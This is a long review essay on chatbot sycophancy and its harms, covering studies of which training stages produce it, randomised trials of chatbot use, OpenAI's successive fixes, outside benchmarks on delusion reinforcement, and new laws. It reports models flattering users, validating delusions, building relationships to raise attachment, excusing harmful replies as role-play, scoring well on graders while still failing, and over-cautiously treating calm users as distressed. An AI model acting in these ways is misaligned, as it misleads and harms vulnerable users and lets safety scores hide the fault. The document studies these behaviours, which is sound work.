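For several years, the usual explanation of sycophancy was that raters reward it. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, a 2023 paper by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, was the main source for this explanation. It found that both people and preference models often preferred well-written sycophantic replies. That is a reason to expect training to increase sycophancy, but it doesn't show by how much. A 2022 study by Perez and colleagues had already found that large pretrained models agree with a user's stated opinions, and that RLHF neither increased nor reduced this.

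Some developers now publish their models at every stage of training, so researchers can compare the stages. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three such model families, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, on three benchmarks. The first measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user argues with it. The second measures agreement with the user's opinions, and the third measures how far the model's advice validates users, accepts their assumptions and avoids directness. The table averages the results for the three families. In the "imitation" stage, a model learns from example replies, and in the "preference training" stage, it learns from pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

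| Benchmark | Base model | After imitation | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons correct answers | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
| Agrees with opinions | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 92.9% |
| Validates users in advice | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% | 78.4% |

Most of the sycophancy appeared before preference training. Preference training raised it in four of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the others. The validation score, which is closest to what the families and patients describe, rose by 31 points during imitation training and barely changed afterwards. The largest later increase, nearly 12 points in OLMo 3's agreement with opinions, came in a further stage of reinforcement learning that rewards answers a computer can check.

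Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of the sycophancy in the training data. They identified a pattern of activity inside each model that accompanies sycophantic answers, and measured how strongly each dataset triggered it. The four datasets that triggered it most strongly in each model all came from the imitation stage, which also used far more data. Yang and colleagues describe this evidence as suggestive and not proof of a cause.

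Other studies place the origin of sycophancy elsewhere, and *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial explanation for the disagreement. Most studies count how often a model changes its answer, which depends both on how strongly the user's claim influences the model and on how firmly the model held its answer. Suppose the claim shifts the log-odds two points toward the wrong answer. A model that favored the right answer by one point will switch, and a model that favored it by three won't, though the claim influenced both equally. Later training makes models firmer, so a finished chatbot can change its answers less often than its base model even if the user's claim influences it just as much.

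In 13 models, Yao and colleagues found two kinds of sycophancy with different origins. All the base models shifted towards a claim in the prompt, and shifted further if it came from a professor than from an unreliable source. This shift must come from pretraining. But when a user objected to an answer without giving a reason or an alternative, base models mostly kept the answer, while every model with later training gave it up more often than its base model did. If the objection named another answer, most of the models with later training abandoned firmly held answers almost as readily as loosely held ones.

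The two papers don't fully agree. In Yang and colleagues' tests, base models abandoned correct answers more often than finished models did. But those tests used increasingly elaborate arguments, including citations, while Yao and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and models of about seven or eight billion parameters. Base models are also awkward to test in conversation because they haven't learned to hold one. Neither study involved delusions or users in distress.

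Both are compatible with Shapira and colleagues' theory that training on a reward amplifies tendencies the starting model already has. If so, the sycophancy would come from pretraining and imitation, and training on approval would increase it by an amount that depends on the reward. The open models were trained on fixed sets of preferred and rejected replies, not on ratings from a product's users, so their small increases don't contradict the large ones in the therapy experiment.

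Approval may also influence a model earlier in training than these comparisons can detect. Developers often take some of their example replies from existing chatbots, as OpenAI says it does. If those chatbots learned to flatter from people's ratings, a new model could pick up the habit by imitating them, and researchers comparing training stages would attribute it to the imitation stage.

Sycophancy in a transcript is poor evidence that a company trained its chatbot on user approval or engagement, because an open model can validate users heavily before any preference training. Plaintiffs and attorneys general in the lawsuits often treat it as a sign of such training. A sudden change between two versions of the same chatbot, as in OpenAI's April 2025 update, is better evidence because both versions may share the same pretraining.

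## Randomised studies of people who use chatbots

Researchers can also make two chatbots differ in a chosen way and randomly assign people to use one or the other. With enough participants, the groups will be similar in age, loneliness, illness and other traits, so a clear difference between them afterwards probably comes from the chatbot. Some of these studies test whether real people approve of replies that are bad for them, as the simulated users in the training experiments were designed to do. Others test whether using a chatbot makes people worse off, which could happen whatever the company rewarded in training.

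### Whether people prefer the advice that misleads them

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied advice about quarrels in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first compared 11 models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, with people. They gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where users describe a dispute and others vote on whether they were in the wrong. The vote had gone against the poster in every case, but on average the models took the poster's side 51% of the time. In an example that The Decoder reproduces, someone asked whether it was all right to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top-voted human answer was that the lack of bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called it unfortunate that the park had no bins.

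The paper's headline figure is that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This is probably a gap in percentage points, since the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero by design. On ordinary requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39% of the time and the models apparently did so about 87% of the time. These rates exclude replies that didn't clearly take a side. For a typical model, that left only 885 of the 3,027 requests, so the models endorsed users' actions less often than 87% suggests.

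Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined being the person at fault in a Reddit dispute and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with Reddit voters that they were at fault. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a live chatbot, either sycophantic or critical, over eight turns. The sycophantic chatbot took the user's side about as often as leading commercial models do. The table gives the effect of sycophancy in points on a seven-point scale.

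| Outcome | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, stated source varied | Real dispute, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Intention to come back | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The live chat was the most realistic of the three and had the smallest effects, but the effects were in the same direction in all three. People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot became surer of themselves and less willing to apologise, and they gave it better ratings. The ratings of real Claude conversations couldn't show whether users would have preferred a franker reply. Here, half the participants were randomly assigned to receive franker replies, and they liked them less.

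The preference was fairly mild. By a rough calculation from the paper's margin of error, a randomly chosen person who used the sycophantic chatbot in the live chat would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 59% of the time. A reward model trained on such ratings would still favour responses that agree with the user.

It is less clear that the sycophantic advice did harm. Nobody had judged the real disputes, so some participants may have been in the right and had nothing to apologise for. The experiments also had no neutral chatbot, because people tended to take replies meant as neutral for mild approval, so the results can't show whether flattery made people more stubborn or criticism made them more contrite. This matters less for the question about ratings, because in either case people gave higher ratings to the advice that left them less willing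 to make amends.

In one variation, a warm, human-like tone made no difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. So if training a model for warmth harms its users, it may do so mainly by making the model agree with them more. In another, people who were told the advice came from an AI thought less of it than people who were told a person had written it, but it influenced them no less. Participants often described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" or "fair". The unwarned user in Chandra and colleagues' simulations made the same mistake.

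Cheng and colleagues found these effects across personality types, demographic groups and levels of familiarity with AI. In a preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), they concluded that "anyone" could be susceptible, and in the journal version, "almost anyone". So a person doesn't have to be ill to reward a chatbot for bad advice. But being talked out of an apology is very different from losing touch with reality, and these experiments don't show that one leads to the other.

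### The OpenAI and MIT trial

Researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran the best-known trial of whether chatbot use itself does harm (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive or unhealthy use.

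None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on any of the four outcomes. People who chose to use ChatGPT more had worse outcomes in every condition, and those who trusted the chatbot more or felt more drawn to it were more dependent on it.

Only the first of these findings is a randomised result. The second is a correlation, which may exist only because lonely people use chatbots more. News coverage still focused on the correlation, as in *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*, a press article that MIT Media Lab reposted. Fang was wary of people concluding from the findings that more use necessarily does harm.

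*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025), OpenAI's companion paper, reports that voice was associated with better wellbeing after controlling for how long people used the chatbot. But the assigned voice could affect how long people used it. If an engaging voice made lonely people talk for longer, for instance, the voice users and text users who used the chatbot for ten minutes a day would no longer be alike, and comparing them would undo part of the randomisation. The trial's revised abstract doesn't repeat the claim.

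Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether using a chatbot is better or worse than not using one. The lack of an effect is weak evidence against the idea that a more engaging product makes people more dependent, because participants had only about 32 conversations each, or roughly one a day, and because "engaging" described the voice's manner, not training based on how long people stayed.

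Phang and colleagues also ran automated classifiers over more than three million ChatGPT conversations, looking for signs of emotion such as affectionate language or requests for support. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of these signs. Most people used ChatGPT in a fairly neutral way, and in a survey of about 4,000 users, only a minority considered it a friend. If the harm is similarly concentrated, we won't learn much about it from a trial's average outcome.

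The paper also shows that some people at OpenAI knew a chatbot might exploit social cues such as flattery and mirroring to raise its ratings. It warns of this danger and cites Williams and colleagues' training experiments as a reason for concern. OpenAI released its sycophantic update within weeks of the paper's appearance, though the researchers who wrote the warning may have had nothing to do with the update.

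### A month with a chatbot that seeks a relationship

The most informative trial changed the chatbot's behaviour directly. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) trained a "steering vector" for Meta's open model Llama-3.1-70B. The vector is a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal activity while it writes. Adding it made the model joke, claim feelings and experiences, and show an interest in the relationship, while subtracting it made the model formal and distant. A multiplier between −1 and +1 set the dose. It was harder for users to talk the model out of this behaviour than out of an instruction in the system prompt.

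In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to one of five versions of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or British politics and whether the model remembered earlier conversations.

Kirk and colleagues borrowed a distinction from addiction research between liking something and wanting more of it. The two usually go together, but a gambler may keep wanting to play after he has stopped enjoying it. The researchers measured liking by asking people after each conversation how likeable and engaging the chatbot was. They measured wanting by asking people each week whether they felt sad that the conversations were over, and at the end of the study whether they would seek AI companionship in future.

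At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to four points, partly because people had come to find the distant versions more engaging. They never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful. Yet those versions left people about six points sadder at the end of each week, and this difference grew over the month. People who used them were also about six points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future.

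People felt slightly better right after talking to a relationship-seeking version of the chatbot, but the improvement faded over the weeks. The estimated effect on emotional health, a combination of depression, anxiety and wellbeing scores, was zero, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations (a common measure of how much people differ from one another). The relationship-seeking version had no significant effect on loneliness and social connection either.

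These results show one way approval can be a bad proxy. A company that collected ratings after a single conversation would overestimate the appeal of relationship-seeking behaviour nearly threefold, compared with ratings a month later. Kirk and colleagues suggest that training on such early ratings may explain why current chatbots are so sociable and sycophantic. But people still rated the relationship-seeking versions higher after a month, so a company that waited for the later ratings would still choose them, though by a smaller margin. A company that used people's intention to come back would have even more reason to choose them.

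Liking and attachment peaked at a moderate dose of +0.5, while the strongest dose put people off. A company that tuned its chatbot for appeal would therefore tend to stop at about the level that produced the most attachment. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and put the median 2025 model at about +0.28. However, they produced these effects without training a model on approval, so the trial shows what such training might reward but leaves open whether it made commercial chatbots behave this way.

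#### How strong the evidence of dependence is

The evidence for wanting is weaker than the evidence for fading enjoyment. The rise in sadness came mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose access. Since 93% of them enjoyed the study, some regret at its end is hardly a symptom. The researchers also let people spend some extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot. About 44% did so, and their odds of doing so were twice those of people in a separate trial who had talked to it only once. But on average, people were no more likely to say goodbye to the relationship-seeking versions than to the distant ones.

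Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as showing signs of forming a dependency, because they came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Relationship-seeking versions added about one such person for every 23 who used them, or one for every 11 when the conversations were also personal. These figures reflect only whether people's questionnaire answers rose or fell over a month. They are not a rate of addiction, since they presumably include many people whose answers barely changed.

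The Raines' complaint against OpenAI blames several features for making their son dependent on the chatbot, including memory of personal details and simulated emotion and empathy. In this trial, memory had little effect on attachment and none on health, but simulated emotion and empathy did increase attachment. The steering vector also made the model more sycophantic. Its score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% to 89% across a slightly wider range of doses than participants received, so the trial can't fully separate the effects of friendliness from those of agreement.

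A month with a relationship-seeking version also moved people about five points closer to believing that AI is really conscious, while a single conversation had no effect. Most participants still didn't think AI was conscious. Belief in a sentient chatbot is a common theme in the delusion cases, so it matters that ordinary use can nudge people towards it.

After a month, people who discussed personal matters with the chatbot had slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who debated politics with it. Their emotional health was no worse than that of people who had talked to the chatbot only once. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect a missed opportunity rather than direct harm, though they did not randomly assign people to the one-conversation trial or the month-long one.

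### Company and therapy

In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) tested whether texting a supportive chatbot eased loneliness among 296 first-semester university students. For two weeks, the students texted either a chatbot called Sam, which the researchers had designed on principles from relationship science, or a randomly chosen fellow student. A third group wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and Sam did no better than the journal, according to the University of British Columbia's announcement, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026).

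The psychologist Nicholas Epley, quoted in Fortune (2026), offers a possible explanation. He thinks talking to a chatbot doesn't give people the sense of being known that they get from another person. Kirk and colleagues' results only partly fit this. Their participants felt better understood by the relationship-seeking versions than by the distant ones, but the feeling declined in both groups over the month.

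The strongest evidence of benefit comes from a trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot built by researchers at Dartmouth College. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, by Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, studied 210 adults who had depression or generalised anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. Some received Therabot and the others were put on a waiting list. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports that symptoms of all three kinds improved more with Therabot than on the waiting list. Therabot's users said they could trust it about as much as a human professional, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025).

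This trial deserves weight because, unlike the others, it recruited people for their mental health problems and compared their symptoms with those of similar people without the chatbot. Its results make it hard to argue that emotional conversations with a language model are inherently harmful. Many people can't get a therapist, and for some of them a chatbot like this could be much better than nothing.

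Comparison with a waiting list favours the treatment, though, because people on the list know that they are getting no treatment, while the others get attention, daily prompts and the expectation of feeling better. Sam might also have looked helpful compared with a group that did nothing. The high level of trust isn't evidence of benefit either, since Cheng and colleagues' participants trusted the sycophantic chatbot more than the critical one.

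Therabot differs from a companion chatbot mainly in its makers' goal and how they measured success. Heinz and colleagues based it on established forms of psychotherapy, and they note that existing companions can be highly engaging but are "not trained or evaluated for treating clinical-level mental health symptoms". They judged Therabot by symptom scores. A chatbot that kept depressed people coming back every evening without reducing their symptoms would fail this trial but do well in an A/B test like Chai's.

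Some of the features that plaintiffs object to are also found in chatbots that help people. The Mental Elf, a website that reviews mental health research, reports the researchers' suggestion that Therabot worked partly because people could use it at any time and talk to it freely. The Raines say that availability at any hour was one of the features that harmed their son. Whether constant access helps or harms may depend on the quality of the chatbot's advice, and if so, removing that access would leave the bad advice uncorrected.

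### Rare harms in short trials

None of these trials set out to recruit people who were psychotic or in a suicidal crisis, and it would be hard to justify giving such people a sycophantic chatbot. A sample of the general public will contain too few of them to measure the harm. At Scott Alexander's estimated rate of one case of AI psychosis per 10,000 people a year, we would expect about 0.02 cases in a four-week trial with 2,028 participants. Kirk and colleagues gave every participant a button for reporting harm, and participants used it only to report technical problems. We would expect that result even if the chatbot were dangerous to one person in 10,000.

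The trials also measured mood, attachment and attitudes, but averages of these can hide serious harm to a minority. Suppose a relationship-seeking chatbot left 2% of its users worse off by two standard deviations, a severe decline, and didn't affect anyone else. Average emotional health would fall by 0.04 standard deviations, which is within the margin of error in Kirk and colleagues' trial. Their result therefore rules out a substantial effect on the typical user but is compatible with the targeted harm that Williams and colleagues found.

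Participants also spent little time talking to the chatbots. Someone who attended all of Kirk and colleagues' sessions talked to the chatbot for at most three and a half hours over the month. Adam Raine's parents say he was averaging 3.7 hours a day by March 2025. If harm builds up over hundreds of hours, or requires someone to stop sleeping and seeing friends, these trials were far too short to detect it.

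Companies have since replaced most of the models in these studies, and the newer ones could be better or worse. The first results of the OpenAI and MIT trial came out in March 2025. The trial ended before OpenAI released either of the GPT-4o updates that Altman called too sycophantic, so its participants never used the versions people most want to know about.

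## What happened when companies and lawmakers tried to stop the harm

OpenAI has replaced ChatGPT's main model several times since its trial with MIT, partly to stop the harm, and the results help test the two readings. If the consumer-safety reading is right, ordinary measures such as better testing, age limits and warnings should work once a company takes them seriously. If the proxy reading is right, each fix should work only partly and the trouble should return in new forms, because users still reward the behaviour the company is trying to remove. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares predicted whack-a-mole, although they thought companies had a decent chance of eventually controlling the problem.

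A partial fix doesn't distinguish the two readings, because ordinary product defects can also take more than one fix, as when a car maker recalls the same model twice. It is more useful to know whether the behaviour becomes less common when a company trains against it, whether it stays that way in later models, and whether the same training pressure produces another fault instead. Most of the available figures come from OpenAI, which wrote the tests, ran them and decided which results to publish.

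### From a new system prompt to GPT-5

OpenAI first tried to fix the April 2025 update with a new system prompt, which it added the night before it began withdrawing the model. OpenAI says the prompt quickly reduced much of the harm, but gives no figure. The company also promised that bad behaviour could block future launches even if A/B tests looked good.

OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5 System Card*, a safety report published with the model in August 2025, that system prompts are easy to change but affect a model's output less than further training does. It therefore trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic by scoring replies for sycophancy and using the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test conversations, the score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's standard model. OpenAI's launch announcement described this as a fall in sycophantic replies from 14.5% to under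 6%. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common in replies to free users and 75% less common in replies to paying users.

These are large improvements, but OpenAI reported a sycophancy score after training the model to do well on one. A model can learn to avoid only the flattery that the grader detects. The A/B figures are better evidence because they come from real conversations, though they still depend on how replies were classified as sycophantic.

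OpenAI also kept using user approval in training. GPT-5 includes a router that sends each prompt to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. OpenAI continuously trains the router on several signals, including which responses users prefer and when they switch models. In its launch announcement, OpenAI conceded that making a model less sycophantic can make users less satisfied.

### The return of GPT-4o

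OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025. Many users protested, including some who had come to think of GPT-4o as a friend. Within about a day, Altman said paying subscribers could have it back. A week later, OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer because people had found it too formal, and said its tests showed no increase in sycophancy.

In September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced parental controls and a plan to send sensitive conversations to reasoning models. The controls let a parent link their account to a teenager's, restrict some features and receive an alert if the system detects acute distress. By the end of the month OpenAI was testing the routing, which could move a GPT-4o user to another model for a single message. GPT-4o users reacted so strongly that Nick Turley explained the change in a public statement, which Willison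 (2025) reproduced. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when, by its own account, only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

OpenAI kept GPT-4o available for six months after releasing a model it considered less sycophantic, because customers wanted GPT-4o. GPT-4o did nothing to prevent its own removal. People who liked it resisted, and OpenAI could have ignored them, which supports the consumer-safety reading's view of who was at fault. But their protests are also an example of users' approval delaying a fix, as the proxy reading predicts.

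### The October 2025 update

OpenAI updated GPT-5 again on 3 October 2025, this time to improve its replies to people in distress. More than 170 clinicians helped, for example by writing ideal replies and rating the model's answers. OpenAI estimates that in live traffic, replies that fell short of its guidelines became 65% less common in conversations about mental health emergencies and about suicide or self-harm, and about 80% less common in those showing emotional reliance. The table shows the share of replies that automated graders scored as following OpenAI's policies in deliberately difficult test conversations.

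| OpenAI's test | GPT-5, August version | GPT-5, October version |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of delusion, psychosis or mania | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Self-harm: user expresses intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Self-harm: requests for instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |

The August score for delusions is low for a model that OpenAI had just trained to be less sycophantic. That training evidently didn't teach the model how to respond to delusions, such as OpenAI's example of someone who thought aircraft were stealing their thoughts.

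The size of the improvement is less certain. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so a new model would probably have scored better even without much real progress. OpenAI had also just made the August version warmer, and some of the gain may have come from undoing that. Clinicians who compared the October model with GPT-4o saw smaller improvements: 39% fewer undesirable replies about mental health, 52% fewer about self-harm and 42% fewer about emotional reliance. The automated scores for delusions imply about 90% fewer bad replies. The comparisons used different conversations and different older models, but the clinicians' figures are probably the safer guide.

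The update also weakens some of the evidence that Yudkowsky and Soares cite. In August 2025, they argued that AI companies had tried and failed to stop the behaviour. OpenAI had by then trained its models against flattery, but according to the GPT-5 system card, it was still working out how to measure emotional dependence and distress. Much of the behaviour they describe as persisting occurred before OpenAI had trained its models specifically to handle delusions.

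### What independent tests found

Several outside researchers have tested successive models, most of them with simulated users. In psychosis-bench, by Au Yeung and colleagues, many models confirmed the delusions of a scripted user. The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking* describes a test by the AI researcher Sam Paech. An open model called Kimi K2 plays a trusting, easily influenced person in 30 conversations of 20 turns each, and GPT-5 grades every reply on nine criteria, such as whether it pushes back, suggests getting help or reinforces a delusion. The article reports that in 2025 GPT-5 and an OpenAI reasoning model, o3, scored above 86, while a version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 22.4. GPT-5 graded its own replies too, but the gap is so wide that some companies must have been doing much better than others.

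In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues adapted this test to the ChatGPT app. Most researchers reach a model through its API, a channel for programmers that can leave out the app's system prompt and filters. Kirgis and colleagues ran 14 scenarios on GPT-4o and GPT-5, both in the app and through the API. Assistants copied Kimi K2's messages into ChatGPT by hand, and two people graded each reply for four good behaviours and four bad ones.

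In the app, GPT-4o showed about three times as much bad behaviour per turn as GPT-5. The two models suggested outside help about equally often, but GPT-4o did so mostly near the start of a conversation and GPT-5 mostly near the end. GPT-5's timing is better because a user who has been getting worse for 20 turns needs help more than one who has just started talking. But GPT-5 was still sycophantic nearly once per reply on average and flattered the user more often than it pushed back. The threefold difference is approximate because there were few conversations and the graders agreed only moderately.

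GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour through the API as in the app, and suggested outside help about a fortieth as often. OpenAI's routing may explain part of this gap, if the app was already passing the worst moments to another model. If so, the gap is modest independent evidence that routing helped. It also means that tests through the API can overstate the danger of the app.

Kirgis and colleagues also compared their early October 2025 results for GPT-5, which they tested through the API, with Paech's from August. The August version showed about ten times as much bad behaviour as good, while the October version showed far more good behaviour than bad. They present the reversal as a warning that companies change models without telling anyone. The obvious explanation is OpenAI's update of 3 October, although the company didn't publish figures for it until 27 October. The reversal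 is probably the best outside evidence that the update worked. The poor August result is harder to reconcile with GPT-5's high score on Spiral-Bench, but OpenAI sold both a fast model and a reasoning model as GPT-5, and the two results may come from different models.

#### Replaying real conversations

*DelusionEval*, published in August 2026, tests newer models on conversations from real people who came to harm. Moore and colleagues had each model write the next reply at many points in those conversations. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.1, scored the replies for 16 behaviours. The table shows how often sycophancy and three kinds of harmful behaviour appeared.

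| Source of the replies | Delusional | Sycophantic | Relationship-building | Facilitates harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original conversations | 86.2% | 62.2% | 67.0% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 50.3% | 35.5% | 36.0% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | about 21% | 11.1% | under 1% |

Every later model looks good against the top row because the researchers chose these passages for the behaviour they contained. In a fairer comparison, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, delusional replies fell by 69%, close to the reduction OpenAI claimed for its own fixes, and sycophantic replies fell by about 40%.

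GPT-4 Turbo, the model before GPT-4o, gave delusional replies 32.3% of the time. The rate rose to about 50% with GPT-4o, stayed there with GPT-4.1, and then fell well below GPT-4 Turbo's level. Sycophancy only returned to roughly its GPT-4 Turbo level. OpenAI thus seems to have substantially improved how its models handle delusions, but to have mostly undone an earlier increase in sycophancy. As in the earlier study of chat logs, though, the sycophancy category includes some ordinary encouragement.

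Other companies' models varied widely. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, gave delusional replies about 13% of the time, slightly less often than GPT-5.4, and was the least sycophantic model tested. But it discouraged harm only 5.0% of the time, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave delusional replies 64.1% of the time, and a version of xAI's Grok 4.20 did so about 70% of the time. Newer and larger models were not reliably safer. Within Anthropic's Claude family, for example, relationship-building rose from 13.6% in the small Haiku 4.5 to 27.0% in the larger Opus 4.7. Companies seem able to greatly reduce the behaviour if they work on it. If it were an unavoidable result of training chatbots to please people, one company would be unlikely to have reduced it so much while another did not.

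Giving a model more time to reason made little difference. Moore and colleagues read the reasoning of a larger Qwen3.5 model and found that it often excused a harmful reply as fiction or role-play. In one case, the reasoning was that the model shouldn't claim to be sentient "in a scientific sense", but that within the story it was alive through the user's love. This fits the imitation explanation better than one based on approval, although a model's written reasoning may not be the cause of its reply.

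These results could be too favourable or too harsh. The researchers replaced people's names with invented ones, which may have alerted a model that it was being tested. The tests also left out ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, which may be why GPT-4o behaved better when retested than the original chatbots had. OpenAI and Google helped to fund the work, although the results don't reflect especially well on either company.

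### Slips and long conversations in 2026

OpenAI's later figures are generally good, but they don't rise steadily. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse on mental health than the October version of GPT-5. Before releasing GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026, the company introduced a harder test in which a deliberately difficult simulated user responds to what the chatbot writes over a long conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) gives the share of the chatbot's messages that followed policy.

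| Simulated conversations about | GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 83.2% | 100% | 98.5% |
| Emotional reliance | 94.5% | 95.2% | 99.2% |
| Self-harm | 84.5% | 92.0% | 91.1% |

Even the newest of the three broke OpenAI's rules in about one in 11 messages about self-harm. Ordinary conversations are easier, so the failure rate for real users should be lower, but the problem is far from solved.

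Users complained that GPT-5.2, which got the perfect score, kept telling them to take a breath and that they weren't broken, and some reportedly cancelled their subscriptions, according to Data Phoenix. A model can apparently score perfectly on handling distress while treating people who aren't distressed as if they were. This is another example of Goodhart's law, with a safety score as the proxy. For GPT-5.3, OpenAI used feedback from users to reduce caveats and assumptions about their feelings.

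The new model did slightly worse on self-harm, both in the simulated conversations and on a fixed set of difficult ones, where its score fell from 92.3% to 89.5%. OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies about self-harm when it tried the model on real users. The company had again changed a model to please its users and some safety scores had fallen, but this time, unlike in April 2025, the loss was small and OpenAI measured and published it. Two days later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reported that its new reasoning model did better than its predecessors in all the simulated conversations.

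Long conversations have been harder to fix. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in long conversations about self-harm. But in May 2026, it announced that further training had improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 16% in those about harming others. If the 50% figure means that the share of safe replies rose by half, that share was at most two-thirds before the training. The May tests were evidently much harder than the October ones, because they concentrated on requests that look harmless without the user's earlier messages.

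The same update added "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next for a limited time. OpenAI says they improved safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases that spanned several conversations. The Raines blame ChatGPT's memory for deepening their son's dependence, while OpenAI now uses a kind of memory as a safeguard. Both could be right, since remembering a user's despair can make a chatbot more intimate or more careful.

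By September 2026, OpenAI was publishing less detail in its main summary. In the *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, its most capable released model, OpenAI claims that the model behaves more safely in high-risk situations that emerge from context and applies limits more consistently for users under 18. The overview gives no figures for self-harm, delusions or sycophancy.

Almost all of these tests grade the chatbot's replies, and none tracks what happens to the users who receive them. A company could raise every score without knowing whether fewer of its users become deluded or suicidal.

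### Character.AI's ban on chat for minors

In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters by 25 November and limit those conversations to two hours a day until then. It also introduced age checks and offered teenagers other features, such as interactive stories.

A ban should protect any child it keeps out, whatever caused the characters' behaviour, so its success would be weak evidence about training. It doesn't protect adults, or teenagers who pass as adults or move to another app. Neither the company nor outside researchers appear to have published measurements of how the ban affected young people's health. Researchers could still try to measure this by comparing 17-year-old users with 18-year-olds before and after the ban, since the two groups should otherwise be very similar.

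### Laws and inquiries

California's companion-chatbot act, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It requires operators to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users and to tell people that the chatbot is a machine when they might otherwise be misled. Operators must also remind users they know are minors to take a break at least every three hours. People injured by a violation can sue. An earlier draft would also have restricted rewards designed to encourage excessive use, but legislators removed that provision. The act still leaves companies free to train chatbots on engagement.

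From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. That number will be hard to interpret, because it could rise if chatbots made more users suicidal or if they got better at detecting suicidal users.

A second Californian law, AB 316, bars companies that develop or use an AI system from arguing in their defense that it caused the harm autonomously. CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court claiming chatbot gave advice* (2026) reports that the parents of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old who died of an accidental overdose in May 2025, are relying on this law in their suit against OpenAI. Their lawyers argue that the company is liable "no matter how clever, independent, willful, spiteful, uncontrolled" its product may be. The court may have to decide whether the law applies to a death that happened before it took effect.

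This law makes part of the dispute between the two readings irrelevant in court. Even if the proxy reading is correct, and training produced behaviour that nobody at the company wanted or expected, the company couldn't escape liability by arguing that the model acted on its own. It could still argue that the chatbot didn't cause the death.

Federal regulators have mostly asked companies for information. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Character.AI's parent company and xAI, to explain how they make money from engagement and how they test their chatbots for harm to children. If the FTC publishes the answers, they could show which companies used engagement as a training target. Congress held five hearings in 2025 that covered chatbots and mental health, as Moore and colleagues note.

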